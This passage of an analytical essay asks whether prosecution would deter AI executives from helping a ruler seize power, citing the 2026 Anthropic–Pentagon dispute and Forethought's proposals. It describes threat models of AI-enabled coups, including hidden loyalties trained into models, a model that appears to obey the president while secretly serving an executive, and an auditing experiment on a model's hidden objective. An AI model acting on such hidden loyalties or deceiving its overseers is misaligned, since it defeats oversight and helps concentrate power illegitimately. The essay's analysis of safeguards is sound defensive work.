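*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the administration prefers this approach over regulation and that the vice-president praised it when the companies signed. An order that Trump signed earlier in the year likewise invited companies to let security agencies examine new models before release, but gave the government no power to block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). Voluntary promises can at least start within months, while Congress may take years to pass a law.

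### What it cost Anthropic to refuse

In 2026 the same government acted against Anthropic after the company refused a demand. Anthropic supplied its model Claude to the military but did not allow the Pentagon to use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). After Anthropic refused, Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company, and Hegseth declared it a supply chain risk. Defence contractors could no longer use Claude in their Pentagon work, though MeriTalk reported that they could still use it elsewhere.

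Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged him in two courts. In August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against a critic. She noted that the Pentagon had kept trying to work with Anthropic after calling the company a danger, which did not suggest "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur", as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her. After the ruling, Pentagon undersecretary Emil Michael announced that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. Lin's ruling did not cover the designation under the other statute, so he was not necessarily defying her.

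On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld that second designation, two to one. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform tasks the Pentagon considered authorized (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Trump had appointed both judges in the majority (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). American judges of all kinds tend to defer to the government on national security, so their ruling doesn't show that he controls them.

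An executive who gets an illegal request from a president is likely to refuse only if the legal penalty for complying is worse than what the president can do to him for refusing. In this dispute, the president's threat was bearable. Anthropic lost its Pentagon work, but nobody went to prison, and by late September its leaked share prospectus described a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the White House accord four days after the appeals court ruled against the company. A smaller company that depended on government contracts might have given in.

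### Could a president stop the prosecutors in time?

The first premise is that an allied ruler can disable the bodies that punish. An American president could probably stop federal prosecutors from pursuing a friendly AI executive, because they answer to him, and he can now dismiss the heads of most regulators too. The states are the main obstacle. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that six months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI, a growing number were doing so. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects employees who report catastrophic risks and lets the state's attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation from a company.

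Congress could take some of that power away. A House draft from June would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would also override state laws, but in exchange would give companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. Such a law might make companies much more careful if they were all on bad terms with the president. But a company he liked could face less enforcement than before, because federal officials could choose not to use their new powers and the states would have lost theirs.

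Even then, a state could presumably prosecute an executive for ordinary crimes, such as breaking into opposition lawmakers' email or falsifying accounts. But it would need evidence, and the federal government could refuse to hand over logs from a classified system. So the first premise is largely true of federal enforcement but doubtful for the states.

The second premise is that the ruler can disable the checks soon enough. Elected leaders have taken from about one year to 13 years to neutralize courts or regulators. AI might shorten that, for example by drafting hundreds of new rules or finding grounds to dismiss officials. It might also make capture unnecessary, because a president could ignore court rulings against him if the army's robots obeyed only him.

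But if a plot moves faster than the ruler can capture the courts, those courts are still independent when the insider commits his crime, and they can try him if the plot fails, as Brazil's Supreme Court did with Bolsonaro. A successful coup usually leaves nobody able to prosecute it, so the threat of prison deters only people who think they might fail. A person with exclusive access to an AI far more capable than anyone else's may be confident of success.

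AI could also reduce the chance of getting caught. Today an executive who wanted to give a model a hidden loyalty would need skilled engineers, and any of them might report him. Forethought expects hidden loyalties to become much easier to create once AI systems do the research themselves. Even an honest prosecutor might then never learn that there was a case.

### Whom would the president protect?

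According to the third premise, protection covers private allies as well as officials. Presidential immunity does not, but pardons and dropped cases can.

However, a president has no reason to protect someone who is plotting against him. An executive who secretly made the military's AI systems loyal to himself would be as dangerous to the president as to anyone else. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the head of a national AI project does this and then has combat robots surround the White House. A president who discovered such a plan early would want the plotter in prison, and captured prosecutors would be eager to help. The case for impunity therefore applies only to insiders who help the ruler.

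Even an AI executive who offers the president illegal help might deceive him, by building a model that appears to obey the president but secretly puts the executive's orders first. The president could not easily check, because he would depend on the company's experts or on rivals with weaker models. A cautious president therefore has reason to distrust every AI executive who offers such help.

### How long would the protection last?

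The fourth premise is that the protection lasts. A ruler can't make a binding promise to keep protecting an ally, and the ruler may also lose power. Within five months of taking office, Hungary's new government had detained some of the people the old one had left alone. AI could affect both risks, so it helps to combine them in one calculation.

Suppose a president secretly asks the executive for an unrestricted model to plan how to keep him in office by force if he loses the next election. Seditious conspiracy, a federal crime that covers such plots, carries up to 20 years in prison. The executive's expected punishment is the sentence multiplied by the chance that he serves it:

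Expected punishment = S × [(1 − c) × p0 + c × (1 − (1 − f)(1 − b)) × p1]

S is the sentence, and c is the chance that the ruler captures the checks. If the ruler fails, the executive's chance of conviction is the ordinary one, p0. If the ruler succeeds, the executive is safe unless the ruler falls in time for a new government to bring the case (probability f) or turns on the executive (probability b). The chance that at least one of these happens is 1 − (1 − f)(1 − b), and the chance of conviction is then p1.

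We can use invented values of 20 years for S, 0.7 for c, 0.5 for p0, 0.4 for f, 0.2 for b and 0.4 for p1. The chance that the protection ends is then 1 − 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.52. The expected punishment is 20 × (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.52 × 0.4), or about 5.9 years, compared with 10 years if there were no risk of capture.

Forethought warns that the leaders of an AI-enabled coup could stay in power indefinitely. If AI entrenched the ruler so firmly that f fell to 0.05, the executive's expected punishment would drop to about 4.3 years.

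| Case | c | f | b | Chance of punishment | Expected years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The checks stay independent | 0 | – | – | 50% | 10.0 |
| The ruler will probably capture them | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 30% | 5.9 |
| AI also entrenches the ruler | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 22% | 4.3 |
| AI entrenches him and replaces the executive | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 30% | 5.9 |
| He has already captured the checks, and AI entrenches him | 1 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 10% | 1.9 |

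The fourth row covers the case where the ruler no longer needs the executive. The executive may be indispensable while only his company can run and improve the model. Once the ruler has his own copy and AI systems can maintain it, the executive is mostly a risk to the ruler because of what he knows. Forethought points out that a ruler could replace even loyal supporters of a coup with AI. If that raised the chance of betrayal from 0.2 to 0.5, it would cancel out the executive's whole gain from the ruler's entrenchment.

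An insider could try to stay indispensable by keeping a password or a hidden loyalty in the model. That might protect him for a while, but a ruler who suspected it would have an even stronger reason to arrest him. Competition also weakens his position. The Pentagon could order the removal of Claude within 180 days presumably partly because other companies sold similar models.

In the third row, 3 of the 4.3 years come from the possibility that the ruler never captures the checks. AI can't remove that part of the risk by keeping him in office, but it might by helping him capture the checks. The last row shows that the executive is much safer if he waits until the ruler already controls the prosecutors and courts, so most of the legal risk falls on those who help an aspiring autocrat early.

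The formula treats f and b as independent, which they probably are not. A ruler in danger of losing power might sacrifice an unpopular ally, or he might need his allies more than ever. With the values in the second row, the expected punishment would be about 5.2 years if the ruler turned on the executive only when the ruler was going to fall anyway, and about 6.4 years if he never both turned on the executive and fell. The calculation also leaves out the chance of a pardon, which would lower the expected punishment. It also assumes that a ruler who turned on the executive would need a trial to punish him, but an entrenched ruler might not hold one.

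### Could the insider foresee any of this?

The fifth premise is that the insider can foresee all this when he decides whether to act. He would have plenty of public evidence, such as Trump's pardons and the cases that federal agencies have dropped. He could also ask his company's AI for a private assessment of the legal risk, which may be better than what earlier allies could get from their lawyers.

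Predicting how a particular case will end is much harder. In the Anthropic dispute, two federal courts ruled within a month of each other, one for the company and the other for the government. Both sides presumably had excellent lawyers, and each still lost once. An insider planning a crime would have to predict court rulings, the result of an election perhaps four years away and the moods of one politician.

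He would also have to predict AI progress, because f and b partly depend on it. If he expects AI to entrench the ruler within two years, he may hardly care what a future government could do. If he is wrong, he faces an ordinary criminal trial with a lot of incriminating logs as evidence. People who run AI companies tend to believe strongly in their technology, so they may be more likely than most to make this mistake, which would make them harder to deter.

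### Safeguards that work before the act

Since an insider may not fear punishment, it makes sense to look for measures that prevent the crime. Forethought's main proposals are audits for hidden loyalties, security rules that bind even the chief executive, wider access to the most capable systems, and AI that refuses to help with a coup.

An auditor looking for a hidden loyalty needs to see more than a model's answers, because the model may behave perfectly until the right person gives it an order. In an experiment that Forethought cites, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth failed, and it was the only one that could question the model but not see its training data or internal workings. A model more capable than its auditors might be much better at hiding its objective. Forethought therefore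 wants auditors to see the training data, the code and the records of who changed it. The auditors that the six companies have promised to hire will be far more useful against hidden loyalties if they get that access.

Companies can also make a loyalty harder to insert by splitting the work of training a model among separate teams and requiring several people to approve each change. They can record a digital fingerprint of the finished model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model, and keep copies in several places. Most companies already protect their models from outsiders, but far fewer organizations protect anything from their own chief executive, who can usually overrule the security staff. An independent board would probably have to insist on that protection.

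Shared access means that no small group has much better AI than everyone else. Forethought would make political and strategic abilities widely available, so that a president's opponents could get advice as good as his. It would share dangerous abilities, such as advanced hacking, only with auditors, several parts of government and the people defending important computer systems. Sharing adds risk, because each additional person with access to a hacking tool might misuse it or have it stolen. But an executive who offered a politician secret use of an unreleased model would be offering much less of an advantage if the politician's rivals could use it too.

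The last proposal is to build AI systems that refuse illegal orders. O'Keefe and colleagues make the fullest case for this in *Law-Following AI*. Such a system would obstruct a ruler, as soldiers who fear prison do now, but its refusal would not depend on the threat of prosecution. A president therefore could not get it to act by pardoning everyone involved.

Autocratic legalism is a difficult test for such a system, because rulers who use it take care to make their acts legal. Venezuela's supreme court declared an elected parliament's decisions void, and an AI that simply obeyed the highest court would have helped to enforce the ruling. Forethought warns against training AI to defer completely to any committee or court, because that body could then stage a coup itself. It suggests that the AI might instead predict what the body's members would decide if they acted in good faith. Forethought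 admits that this standard is less well defined. It would also leave engineers at a private company to decide, in effect, which judges to take seriously.

A government can also decline to buy AI that might refuse orders. Forethought hopes that contracts between companies and governments will limit what officials can do with AI, since a government can't change a contract's terms on its own, but the Pentagon could avoid Anthropic's terms by removing Claude and using other suppliers. Anthropic's limits went further than the law, though, and the Pentagon said it wanted only lawful uses. A system that refused only illegal orders would be harder to object to openly. The dispute would then be over who decides what is lawful, and the appeals court's reasoning gives the government a way to win it. If a supplier's power to make its AI refuse authorized tasks counts as a security risk, a president could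 also call a system a security risk for refusing an order his own lawyers had approved.

Forethought accepts that a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards, but replies that removing some would require other people's consent, and that many people might seize power only if it were easy. That seems right about executives, who would have to get past their own boards, engineers and auditors. It is less reassuring about a president, because the White House accord depends on his continued interest and he could abandon it without asking Congress. If several companies had already built the safeguards into their systems by then, he would have to pressure each one to remove them, and at least one has shown that it might refuse.
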